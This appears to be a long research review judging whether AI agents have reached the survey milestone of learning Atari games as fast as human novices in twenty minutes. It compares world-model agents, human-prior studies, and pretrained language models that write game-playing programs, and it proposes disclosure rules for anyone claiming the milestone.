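Every agent that practises in imagination has a mean score above 1 and a median below 1. DIAMOND has a higher mean than STORM but a lower median. Only the two versions of EfficientZero have medians above 1, and only they win more than half of the games. IRIS and STORM win ten each.

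Researchers who develop imagination-based agents often leave EfficientZero out of their comparisons. Peng and colleagues do so for fairness, since search could be added to their models too but would require more computing. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a "state-of-the-art" result in this line of work may be well below the best score on the benchmark. The milestone does not restrict computing enough to rule out search, so EfficientZero V2 is the stronger candidate.

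DreamerV3's results also depend on which scores one uses. Alonso and colleagues list its original scores, which give it a mean of 1.10 and have it beating the tester at nine games. Its revised scores raise the mean to 1.25 but have it beating the tester at only seven. Much of the increase in the mean comes from Up'n Down, where its score rose from 9,234 to 46,910.

Frostbite remains difficult for most of these agents. After nearly two hours of play, EfficientZero scored 296, DIAMOND 274 and IRIS 259, all below the 356 points that first-time players averaged on their first episode. EfficientZero V2 reached 1,136. DreamerV3's revised score is 3,377, but two other teams that retrained it got about 250.

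### Strong agents with weak models

An agent that practises in its own model of Pong and then wins at real Pong seems to have learned how Pong works. In July 2026, Lu and colleagues tested this by examining the models separately from the agents. They trained five agents on Pong for the usual 100,000 steps, then froze each world model so that it stopped learning.

In the first test, a policy that had learned on the real game and had never seen the models played inside each one. At each step it chose a move from the imagined frame, and the model generated the next frame. All five models made obvious mistakes. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's model, and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's. The ball bounced wrongly off the paddle in the model of TWISTER, another transformer-based agent, and reversed in mid-flight in Simulus's. STORM's model failed to respond properly to the player's moves.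 When the agents' own policies chose the moves, the imagined play looked consistent.

Lu and colleagues then trained a policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using that agent's normal training method, and tested the policy on the real game.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
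| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four agents that had won comfortably produced models in which a new player could not learn to win. DreamerV3 is a weaker example because its original policy was already losing. Each result comes from one training run, but the differences for the other four are around 30 points or more, far more than one would expect between runs of a successful agent.

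The pattern extends beyond Pong. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on all 26 games for every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computing per game. The new policies did worse than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Some of STORM's results are so bad that it may have a more specific fault. Its new policy scored zero at Crazy Climber, where random play earns 10,781, probably because it had settled on one useless action.

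Simulus's models had errors, but they were much more accurate than the Pong result suggests. New policies trained entirely inside them beat the professional tester at nine games, including Breakout and Road Runner, compared with 13 for the original agent.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can be useful to its agent without being reliable in general. During normal training, the model only has to predict what happens when the agent plays roughly as it currently does. If the model is wrong about something that matters, the agent acts on the mistake in the real game, fails, and collects the experience that corrects the model. A new policy trained in a frozen model gets no such corrections. It tries moves the original agent had abandoned, and it can learn to exploit errors in the model, such as a ball that disappears.

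To test this explanation, they froze the models partway through training and kept training the original policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then got worse, consistent with the explanation. The effect was weaker for TWISTER and absent for Simulus, and STORM showed no clear trend. Continual correction therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

Alonso and colleagues found the same weakness in a more realistic game. They trained DIAMOND's model on 87 hours of recorded play from the shooting game Counter-Strike, and people could then play inside the model with a keyboard and mouse. It let them jump again in mid-air, which the real game does not allow. The people in the recordings had rarely tried this, so the model had too few examples to learn that a second jump has no effect.

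These results count against the claim that such agents understand the games they win. Someone who understands Pong can predict what the ball will do even when a stranger is playing badly, and all five models failed at that. The agents have learned how to win from the positions they usually reach, with a model that is accurate mainly around those positions. This doesn't affect the milestone, which is based only on score. Lu and colleagues also didn't test EfficientZero, which uses its model before every move and may depend more on its accuracy.

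They also tried to repair the models. Because many of the failures involved the ball, they used an image-segmentation program to mark it in each recorded frame and added a separate penalty for drawing it wrongly. They then trained new policies on the images from each model. The penalty improved the scores of four of the five agents by 6 to 12 points, but the best policy still lost on average, with a score of −1.0. The repair depends on a person deciding that the ball is what matters in Pong. This is a small amount of game-specific knowledge, much less than researchers supply when they write theories of games by hand, with objects and collisions built in.

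## Checking what knowledge the learner brought with it

The milestone forbids game-specific knowledge, so a training penalty designed around the ball in Pong clearly breaks the rule. Most of the help that learners get is harder to classify. People come to a game with years of experience of objects, gravity and other games. An agent that starts from random weights has no such experience, but its designers have usually tested it on the same games they report results on. A language model may have trained on the game's manual.

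A practical way to tell game-specific help from general help is to ask whether it would be available for a game that nobody involved had seen before. A tendency to attend to moving things would be, but the position of the right-hand wall in Breakout would not. The survey doesn't set out this test, but the test fits the phrase "game specific" and applies equally to people and programs.

### What people know before they start

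In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much general knowledge helps a player by removing it piece by piece. They built a browser game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. They redrew the game several times without changing its underlying structure or the shortest route. A new group of 120 people from Mechanical Turk played each version, told only to finish quickly and use the arrow keys.

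| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects given misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
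| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, because nothing on the screen suggested that one block would open another. Players could still see a few distinct things worth investigating. The decoys removed that clue too, and the average time rose to 7.7 minutes. Dubey and colleagues conclude that noticing objects helps even more than recognising them, and that the next most useful assumption is that similar-looking things behave alike.

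The figure of 20 minutes for the hardest version is probably too low. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and nobody could play for longer than 30 minutes. Many who finished said they had managed only by memorising the route. Players also still had some useful knowledge, since objects fell downwards and the left arrow moved the figure left.

One study compared people with a learning agent on a simpler game. Forty people finished it in about 3,000 key presses with ordinary pictures, and another forty needed about 6,500 with meaningless ones. An agent designed to seek out surprising situations took about 4 million actions with either set of pictures. Familiar pictures therefore explain only part of the human advantage, because people were still about 600 times more efficient than the agent without them.

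These results seem to conflict with the Frostbite experiment, in which blurring the animals into generic shapes made no detectable difference to first scores. The blurring hid what the objects were but left them visible, so players could still learn which ones to touch and which to avoid. This can explain only part of the conflict, because plain blocks also left the objects visible in Dubey and colleagues' game, yet more than doubled the solving time. But their game gave no points along the way, so players had to guess its purpose from the pictures. Frostbite rewards every jump onto a white floe, and the floes were not blurred. The Frostbite scores also varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

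The milestone allows a novice to use all of this knowledge, because keys and ladders work much the same way in many games. An agent that starts from random weights has to learn even what an object is within its twenty minutes. It is worse off than the people who played with every visual cue hidden, who took eleven times as long as those who played the original.

### An agent that starts with objects and goals

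Several of the researchers behind the Frostbite experiment later built an agent that works out a game's rules, as they suspected people do. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). It starts with built-in notions of objects, of agents that pursue goals, and of what can happen when two things touch. It receives a list of the objects, their positions and their collisions instead of the screen's pixels.

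EMPA represents the rules of a game in the Video Game Description Language, which researchers use to write simple arcade games. A description specifies how each class of object moves, what happens when members of two classes touch, and what wins or loses the game. With only ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA compares candidates using Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

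Here θ is a candidate set of rules, s is the sequence of game states so far, and a is the sequence of actions. The first term on the right measures how well the rules predict what happened, and p(θ) is how plausible they were before play began. If the player's figure walks into a box and the box slides, every candidate in which boxes are immovable becomes very unlikely. One collision can count against a huge number of candidates, but a network trained on rewards alone may learn nothing from a collision that earns no points.

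To find out more, EMPA looks for pairs of object classes it has never seen in contact and plans a way to bring them together, even if this takes many steps. When it tries to win, it uses the most probable rules to simulate possible futures and searches among them. The search gives credit for winning, for reaching intermediate goals such as picking up a key, and for getting closer to either.

The researchers tested EMPA on 90 games with several levels each, most of them inspired by a research competition, and collected play from 300 people on the same games. They measured learning efficiency as

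(levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

In an invented example, a player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who wins two of the five in 100,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/100,000 = 0.000008, or 1/625 as much.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two thirds. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never won the others. Across all 90 games, Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average.

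Tsividis and colleagues say they didn't intend Double DQN and Rainbow as serious rivals to EMPA. People usually finished the games within 1,000 steps, when both agents are still making random moves by design. The comparison also doesn't include any agents built for Atari 100k. Switching off parts of EMPA is more informative. With random exploration in place of its planned experiments, EMPA failed badly at many games, so its success depends on how it gathers evidence as well as on its built-in notions.

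None of EMPA's starting knowledge is specific to one game, so it would probably satisfy the milestone's condition. But EMPA had a large advantage on these 90 games. The competition's games use the same description language as EMPA, so for those games at least, the correct rules were among its candidates from the start. The correct rules for an Atari game might not be, and the agent would also have to find the objects on the screen. The researchers call their games simpler than Atari's. EMPA shows that general knowledge can make a program learn about as fast as people do, but it hasn't passed the milestone's test on any Atari game.

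### Knowledge that designers add to agents trained from scratch

An agent that starts with random weights can still benefit from what its designers have learned. Suppose a team tests ten settings on every game, with three twenty-minute runs of each, and keeps the best. The team has then used ten hours of play per game to choose that setting, although the agent's official total is twenty minutes.

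How much this matters depends on how much information about a game can reach the agent this way. A learning rate shared by 26 games carries very little information about any one of them. Zhang and colleagues kept most of DreamerV3's settings when they developed DyMoDreamer, which limited how much they could tune. But they chose some new settings by experiment, such as the number of frames between the images it compares. They also checked that its new components helped by testing them on Boxing, Krull, Pong and Road Runner, which are all in the benchmark they use to report its results.

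Bellemare and colleagues originally proposed tuning a method on a few games and testing it on others, which would avoid this problem, but few teams working on Atari 100k do this. Most of BBF's design choices also worked on 29 other games, which suggests that tuning on the usual 26 doesn't explain most of the progress, though it may have inflated the published scores somewhat.

A setting that designers change for only one game can carry much more information about that game. DyMoDreamer uses a lower sampling temperature for Freeway. An agent's policy assigns a probability to each action, and at a low temperature the agent nearly always takes the most probable one. This helps in Freeway because an agent that keeps switching between up and down rarely gets the chicken across the road. An agent that repeats its preferred action may reach the other side and earn its first reward.

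The agent still has to learn to cross, but someone who knows the game has removed the main obstacle. The fix fails the test of whether the same help would be available for an unseen game, because nobody could know in advance that it needed a lower temperature. An agent that detected the lack of reward and lowered its own temperature would pass. The fix affects only one game, but that can matter when several agents finish one win short of half.

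General knowledge doesn't guarantee a better score either. According to Zhang and colleagues, OC-STORM, a rival to DyMoDreamer, needs a pretrained vision model and must be told the number of objects in advance. Its median score on Atari 100k was 0.44, compared with 0.71 for DyMoDreamer, which highlights whatever has moved without identifying it.

### Pretrained models that play directly

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text before anyone asks them to play a game, and vision-language models also learn from images. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested a vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on seven Atari games with rare rewards. For each decision, the model received four recent frames and a list of actions. The prompt was the same for every game, and the model had no practice.

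GPT-4o scored 21 at Freeway after inferring from the picture that it should move up. Rainbow scored 8 after 250,000 steps, and the human reference score was 29.6. At Gravitar, GPT-4o identified its ship and an enemy, fired, and finished with 500 points, also more than Rainbow had after 250,000 steps. But it scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, lost 1,000 points at Private Eye, and scored below the human reference on all seven games.

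Sasso and colleagues call the pattern a "knowing-doing gap". In Montezuma's Revenge, the model correctly described its aim as getting the key, then mistimed the jumps. In Venture, it failed even to identify the small pink square it controlled. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The Freeway result still matters because the model scored 21 points without any training play, so it can't have got that score by learning from the game.

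Playing directly is also slow. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model took 1.29 seconds to choose each action. A game at normal speed would have advanced 77 frames in that time.

### Pretrained models that write programs

A language model can avoid this delay by writing a program that plays the game and revising it between episodes. In Ahmed and colleagues' system, the program chooses an action in about 11 millionths of a second. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote its first program from a general prompt. It then received a record of each episode and its score, and had up to 20 attempts per game.

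In one run of Pong, the program moved the paddle toward the ball's current position and kept arriving late, losing by 8 points. After reading the record, the model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five steps later, and it won the next episode by 18, compared with the professional tester's average of 14.6. This took seven versions of the program and 25,312 steps, which is 28 minutes of play if each step lasts the usual four frames, or seven minutes if it lasts one.

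The published score is the median, over three runs, of each run's best episode score. This overstates the system's typical performance, because 72% of its episodes scored below the best that the same run had already achieved. The system still did better than the standard learning method PPO after 100,000 steps on all six games tested. With 20 million steps, PPO overtook it at Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but not at Space Invaders, Asterix or Fishing Derby.

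Ahmed and colleagues gave the model no rules or demonstration, but its input was a list of labelled objects with their positions and speeds. A label such as "ball" supplies the kind of meaning that Dubey and colleagues removed when they replaced pictures with plain blocks. Labels also make it easier for the model to use what it learned from any text about Pong in its training data.

Earlier systems received much more help. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), Kuang, Rong and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to improve game-playing programs, which reached scores of 21 at Pong, 353 at Breakout and 1,200 at Space Invaders. The first two scores beat the tester's. But the starting code contained game-specific knowledge, such as the positions of the walls and paddles in Pong and the points for each row of bricks in Breakout. The Breakout code also included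 an explanation of why it helps to tunnel through the wall, a strategy that DQN had learned without being given it.

When Kuang and colleagues left out the position of Breakout's right-hand wall, the model inferred it from how the ball bounced. The system could therefore learn some facts from play, and withholding the other facts it was given would have shown how much it depended on them.

The amount of play is also larger than it first appears. Each revision at Pong used a record of 400 steps, plus the score from a test episode of about 4,000 steps. The best program came at the eleventh revision, after about 48,000 steps, nearly three times the milestone's limit. Without feedback from the test episodes, 20 revisions would use only 8,000 steps, but the best score in that case was 7, less than half of the tester's.

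In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) show how much such results depend on engineers' decisions. They started every run of a given game from the same program and varied how much play the model saw before each revision. Longer records worked better for Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while a single step worked better for Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. A team that picks the better option for each game has added knowledge of those games, even if its prompt never mentions them.

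The high-scoring result that comes closest to the milestone's twenty-minute limit is from a blog post, *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026). Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a program to play Breakout, and logged every step of play, starting with the first test of the controls. The first complete program scored 99 after a total of 16,303 steps, or about 18 minutes at four frames a step. The human tester averaged about 30. A later version of the program scored 387 after 43,303 steps, and it eventually reached the maximum score of 864.

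However, Codex knew which game it was working on, and the program read the ball's position from the console's memory, which a human player can't see. A version that used only the screen scored 864 after 14,504 steps of its own. Weng warns against treating this as learning from scratch, because Codex had already worked out the strategy with the memory version. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote programs for 34 browser games using only screenshots and task instructions, with at most eight one-minute attempts per run. The approach therefore doesn't require access to the console's memory, although none of those were Atari games.

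Weng also ran Codex on all 57 Atari games. The results were uneven, but the median score after about 1 million steps, or 18 hours of play, was far above PPO's. One run earned 400 points at Montezuma's Revenge with a fixed sequence of 86 manoeuvres that hardly reacted to the screen. That sequence could fail if the game started slightly differently.

### Pretrained models that infer the rules

Other systems use a language model to write down the rules of a game, then let a separate planner choose the moves. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as the fact that touching a skull kills the player. Their system combines the predictions as

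p(next state | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

where p₁ is the first program's prediction and θ₁ is its weight. The system adjusts the weights to fit the recorded play and discards programs whose weights are very low. Learning many small rules is easier than finding one large program that gets everything right.

PoE-World learned from a human demonstration of under 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 steps of its own play, less than four minutes in total. It lost at Pong, with an average score of −12.3, but PPO still had the worst possible score, −21, after 100,000 steps. PoE-World scored 100 at Montezuma's Revenge by reaching the first key, while PPO scored zero after 20 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues later ran PoE-World with their own choice of language model and reported −17 at Pong.

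The demonstration earned no points in Montezuma's Revenge, but it gave game-specific information by showing how things in the game behave, like the short video that helped new players at Frostbite. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also had to repair the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a later system that writes Atari rules as code, gives the language model a short "game skill file". Anyone claiming the milestone with such a file would have to publish it.

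| System | Main help before or during play | Play used | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o playing directly | Pretraining | None | Freeway 21 | 29.6 |
| PoE-World | Pretraining, demonstration, labelled objects | Under 4 minutes | Pong −12.3 | 14.6 |
| Codex | Pretraining, name of the game, console memory | About 18 minutes | Breakout 99 | about 30 |
| Code to Control | Pretraining, labelled objects | 7 or 28 minutes, depending on step length | Pong 18 (best episode) | 14.6 |
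| Kuang and colleagues' system | Pretraining, labelled objects, facts and strategies | About 54 minutes | Pong 21 | 14.6 |

### Whether pretrained models should count

One argument for admitting learners with prior knowledge is that human novices have had an education too, and Dubey and colleagues found that people become very slow when they can't use what they know. If machines need rich prior knowledge to learn as fast as people, as Lake and colleagues argued, it would be odd to exclude one for having it. Reading about keys, gravity or geometry also involves no training play and gives the learner no game-specific knowledge.

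Pretraining is likely to include material about these particular games. Atari games have manuals, guides and decades of online discussion, and researchers have published many programs that play them. A model trained on the Frostbite manual, for example, has an advantage that human novices would not get in a fair test.

Hiding the game's name may not remove that advantage, since a model can recognise a familiar screen or guess the game from a paddle and a ball. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the model learned a rule from play or recalled it. For example, the revised Pong program predicts the ball's path. The model may have learned to do this from seeing the paddle arrive late, or it may have already known the technique, which is standard advice for writing Pong programs, and left it out of the first attempt.

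At the extreme, a learner that already has the rules may need no practice. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave Codex the source code of several simulated tasks, none of them Atari games. On some tasks, Codex wrote effective programs without trial and error. If sample efficiency is 1/S, where S is the number of samples used, it grows without limit as S approaches zero and no longer measures learning.

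Pretraining should generally be acceptable, but anyone claiming the milestone on a famous game should have to show that the result doesn't depend on recalling that game from the training data. A vision model trained on ordinary photographs raises little concern. A language model would not qualify if it can write a program that plays Breakout well before it has seen the game played, however little play it uses afterwards.

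Experiments can separate the two sources of knowledge to some extent. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) describes a test in which a model infers rules first from unlabelled records of play, then with the game's name and description added. The difference in results indicates how much the extra information helps. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) used a game whose rules the model had failed to recall when asked. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried PoE-World on a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, where it scored −13.7, close to its original result. The most direct solution is to use newly made games, but success on those would be evidence about learning in general, not about Atari.

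### What a claimant should disclose

Anyone who says that a system has met the milestone should publish the following:

- What the system trained on before its counted play, including other games, recordings of people playing, and any known manuals or guides for the test games.
- Its score on each game before any practice, which shows how much it could already do.
- The complete prompt, starting code and feedback messages, with any names for the game or its objects.
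- The form of its input, whether pixels, labelled objects or console memory, and any repairs made to an object detector for a particular game.
- Every setting that differs between games, how the team chose it, and which games the team used while designing the system.
- All play that influenced the final system, including demonstrations, tests of the controls, failed versions and discarded runs. Zhang, Cui and colleagues count every interaction whose result the coding agent can see, and leave out a test only if its result stays hidden from the agent.
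- For a pretrained model, results on altered versions of the games or with the names removed, and the outcome of asking it directly for the rules.
- What the human novices had played, read and watched beforehand, and exactly what instructions they received.

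## Judging whether the milestone has been met

Nobody has published a test of an agent against novices on half of all Atari games after twenty minutes of play, so any verdict on the milestone depends on indirect evidence. Most of it consists of agents' scores after nearly two hours of play, compared with the scores of DeepMind's professional tester. The verdict also depends on how one defines "novices", "Atari games" and "no game specific knowledge".

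### Verdicts from 2021 to 2023

In 2021, soon after EfficientZero appeared, a commenter on an online forum estimated that the agent would reach about 0.3 of the tester's level after twenty minutes. A novice might well score no higher, so the commenter thought that EfficientZero could already have met the milestone, and that AI was probably close if it hadn't.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 of the survey's tasks and marked this one false as of February 2023. He counted a task as achieved only if an AI system had publicly done it, but the survey is only about what is feasible, so he acknowledges that his count of ten achieved tasks is probably too low. He thought the right number could be anywhere from 7 to 15, so several of his marks could be wrong.

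Grace and Levermore judged a related item differently, one that requires AI to outperform professional testers on all Atari games. In 2020, Grace thought Agent57's scores were probably enough to meet it. Almost three years later, Levermore marked it false as well.

Later in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander listed the milestone as not yet reached, though he calls this kind of grading hard and subjective. His list also shortens the survey's wording, sometimes in ways that matter. In the related item, for instance, he replaces the professional testers with "the best human Atari players", a much higher standard. Nobody seems to have published a verdict since, so no published verdict covers EfficientZero V2 or the agents of 2025 and 2026.

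### Checking the 2021 estimate

EfficientZero's mean score after two hours was 1.9 times the tester's. The estimate is a sixth of that, or about 0.3 times the tester's score, because twenty minutes is a sixth of two hours.

Dividing by six assumes the agent's score rises in a straight line from the first minute. The commenter thought a graph of EfficientZero's scores looked roughly straight, but its axis probably counted training updates, not frames of play as the commenter assumed. The axis ran to 220,000, while the benchmark allows 400,000 frames.

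Peng and colleagues trained EADream, their event-aware version of DreamerV3, for 1 million steps as well as the usual 100,000, which allows a test of the straight-line assumption on another agent. If its scores had risen in a straight line, its median at 100,000 steps would have been 0.12, a tenth of its median at 1 million, but it was 0.65.

The straight line predicts too low a score on 21 of the 26 games. At Boxing, for example, it predicts 9 points, but EADream scored 85. It predicts too high a score on the other five, including Gopher, where it predicts about 8,600 points and EADream scored 4,416, and Freeway, where it predicts 3.4 and EADream scored 0.

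On most games, therefore, early play raised the agent's score more than later play did, so the estimate of 0.3 could be too low. The first few minutes may be an exception. Liu and colleagues have their agent, NASDAQ, act at random for its first 2,000 steps, which is more than a tenth of the milestone's allowance. SimPLe also did most of its learning after that point. If scores typically rise slowly, then steeply, and level off, the twenty-minute mark could fall before the steep part on one game and after it on another.

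Using the mean was a clearer mistake, because the milestone depends on the median, which was much lower. Ye and colleagues reported a mean of 1.90 and a median of 1.16 in the conference version of their paper, while another version gives a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09. Scaled down to twenty minutes, either median is about 0.2, so even assuming a straight learning curve, the estimate should have been 0.2 instead of 0.3.

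Also, no single fraction of the tester's score is likely to represent a novice in every game. In Frostbite, a human-normalised score of 0.2 is about 920 points, which newcomers reached after roughly five minutes. In Asterix, it is about 1,870 points, three times the score Bellemare and colleagues recorded for a beginner.

### From two hours to twenty minutes

Measured scores at 18,000 steps would be better evidence than any estimate. Peng et al. and Liu et al. both publish learning curves for all 26 games, but only as graphs, and their tables give scores at 100,000 steps. The table below therefore gives each agent's results at 100,000 steps and a straight-line projection of its median to 18,000 steps. The projections are in the last column, and they can be far off, as the EADream results show.

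| Agent | Games above the tester at 100,000 steps, out of 26 | Median at 100,000 steps | Median projected to 18,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 15 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| EfficientZero | 14 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 14 | above 1 | above 0.18 |
| BBF | 12 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| EASimulus | 12 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 10 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| DreamerV3 (revised scores) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
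| NASDAQ | 7 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

Even without a projection, an agent's wins at 100,000 steps, in the first column of results, give a rough upper limit on its wins at 18,000, because an agent will rarely play better after twenty minutes than after two hours. Three agents beat the tester on at least half of the 26 games after two hours, but none on more than 15. To beat the tester on 13 games after twenty minutes, EfficientZero V2 would have to keep 13 of its 15 wins with less than a fifth of the play.

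Picking the best agent for each game hardly raises this limit. Peng and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Feigenbaum and colleagues together list 16 sets of results for 15 agents. None of those agents beats the tester on 11 of the 26 games: Alien, Amidar, Asterix, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Frostbite, Hero, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye, Q*bert and Seaquest. Choosing the best agent for each game would therefore win 15. Other agents or settings can win some of the 11. For example, BBF narrowly won Chopper Command when it made more updates per step. More play also helps, but slowly. With 1 million steps, or 18.5 hours of play per game, EADream won 17 games but still lost at nine of those 11.

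A novice is easier to beat than the tester, and whether an agent passes depends on how much easier. The next table shows the number of games on which each of three agents would exceed a given fraction of the tester's level, with each game's score projected separately to 18,000 steps. An agent needs 13 games to pass. BBF appears with the lower replay ratio that Feigenbaum and colleagues used.

| Agent | Tester's level | 50% of it | 30% | 20% | 10% |
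|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASimulus | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| BBF | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 3 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 16 |

The three agents in the table would pass if novices typically play at 10% of the tester's level, but fail at 20%. EfficientZero V2 has a higher projected median and would pass at around 20%. If novices play at half the tester's level, the three agents would win four to seven games, so they would fail unless their learning curves bent strongly in their favour.

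The verdict depends less than one might expect on the exact shape of the curves, because these agents score very highly on a few games. At Breakout, Boxing and Krull, EASimulus is around seven or eight times as far above random play as the tester, so it could lose most of that lead and still beat nearly any novice. At Seaquest and Private Eye, no plausible curve would bring it near the tester. The outcome depends on perhaps ten games between these extremes, including Bank Heist, Kung Fu Master, Freeway and Pong, and nobody has measured novices on any of them in a way that fits the milestone.

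### The games with measured beginners

Of the four games on which Tsividis and colleagues tracked new players for fifteen minutes, only Frostbite and Amidar are in Atari 100k.

After two hours at Frostbite, BBF averaged 2,419 points in Feigenbaum and colleagues' runs, and SPR averaged 2,862 in those of Liu and colleagues. EADream scored 3,989 after 18.5 hours, still below the tester's 4,335. If scores rose in a straight line, BBF and SPR would have about 500 to 570 points after twenty minutes. That is more than newcomers scored in their first episode (356 points) but less than those who had played for five minutes (about 1,000). The BBF figure is also unreliable because its five runs had a standard deviation of 1,468 points.

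Amidar looks worse for the agents. The highest score in the three sets of tables is MeanQ-BBF's 292 after two hours, about a sixth of the tester's 1,720. The newcomers had made good progress toward the tester's score within fifteen minutes, so they were probably well ahead of any of these agents. Even with ten times as much play, EADream scored only 673.

The beginner at Asterix is easier to beat. That player scored 620 points, less than half of EASimulus's score after two hours and about a fifth of BBF's. If scores rose linearly, BBF would have around 750 points after twenty minutes and EASimulus about 460, so only BBF would beat the beginner. However, this is a single recorded beginner, and the conditions may not match those of the milestone.

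A novice with twenty minutes of practice would therefore probably beat current agents at Frostbite and Amidar, while either could win at Asterix. Three games are far too few to represent all 57, and researchers chose Frostbite partly because people do well at it. Still, these games show that a novice's level can range from about 5% of the tester's to nearly equal to it, depending on the game and how long the person has played.

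### The verdict under each reading

On a strict reading, the agent must start from random weights, the test must cover the usual 57 games, and the novices must also practise for twenty minutes. No published agent has been shown to meet this standard, and the evidence suggests that none does. An agent would need to win 29 of the 57 games. Even if EfficientZero V2 could match in twenty minutes the 15 wins it gets after two hours of play, it would still need 14 more from the 31 games outside Atari 100k. Those 31 are likely to be harder for agents because of how Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games in Atari 100k. They also include Venture and Stargunner, which newcomers learn quickly.

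This verdict could be wrong if novices are much weaker on other games than on the four that Tsividis and colleagues studied. But novices also did well on the two of those games that favour agents. The verdict would be reversed only if the human scores contained a large error and the agents also learned unusually fast early on.

On a lenient reading, only the 26 games of Atari 100k count, and a novice is someone making a first attempt. A first attempt at Frostbite reaches 7% of the tester's level, and the Asterix beginner reached about 5%. If other games are similar, several agents have probably met the milestone, and EfficientZero may have done so in 2021. The forum commenter's conclusion could then be right even though the calculation behind it was wrong. If a novice is instead someone at 20% to 30% of the tester's level, EfficientZero V2 is too close to call and the other agents probably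 fall short.

If pretrained models are allowed, the best individual results for short play come from systems built on language models, including Codex at Breakout and Ahmed and colleagues' system at Pong. But Codex's program used the console's memory, and the Pong program used labelled objects. Neither team has reported results after twenty minutes on half of a standard set of games. This approach is the most likely to reach the required scores. The condition on game-specific knowledge is harder to meet, because these models were probably trained on a great deal of text about Atari games.

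### What the survey's wording supports

None of these readings matches the survey exactly, but the strict reading is closer on the choice of games. Grace considered the same problem for the item about professional testers, since hundreds of Atari games exist, and thought respondents had probably meant the 57 that researchers use as a benchmark. Respondents could not have had the Atari 100k set in mind, because researchers selected it three years after the survey.

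The milestone excludes only "game specific" prior knowledge, so its wording favours the more permissive reading. That reading would permit training on a thousand unrelated games, but not learning from a guide to Frostbite.

The milestone's wording is least clear about the human baseline, which could be a novice's score on a first attempt or a score after twenty minutes of practice. The second is much harder to beat, and further analysis of agents cannot settle which one the respondents had in mind.

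The survey's definition of "feasible" matters more than any of these choices, because published results are a poor guide to what a leading lab could do within a year. Academic teams developed many of these agents on modest budgets and tuned them for 100,000 steps. Feigenbaum and colleagues, for example, lacked the budget for a higher replay ratio, which they expected to help their ensemble. NASDAQ makes two updates per step, and its network has about a fortieth as many parameters as DreamerV3's. A large lab could combine search, ensembles and far more updates, and tune the system for 18,000 steps using games outside the test set. It could also train a model on other games first.

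Levermore was therefore answering a different question from the survey's. His "false" means that he knew of no public demonstration by early 2023. Under the survey's definition, the milestone is probably feasible as of December 2026, although nobody has demonstrated it. This judgment about what a lab could build is based mainly on pretrained systems, which have already done well on single games in about twenty minutes, using models that a leading lab could now improve on. The main doubt is whether they would do as well without labelled objects, console memory and whatever they have read about the games.

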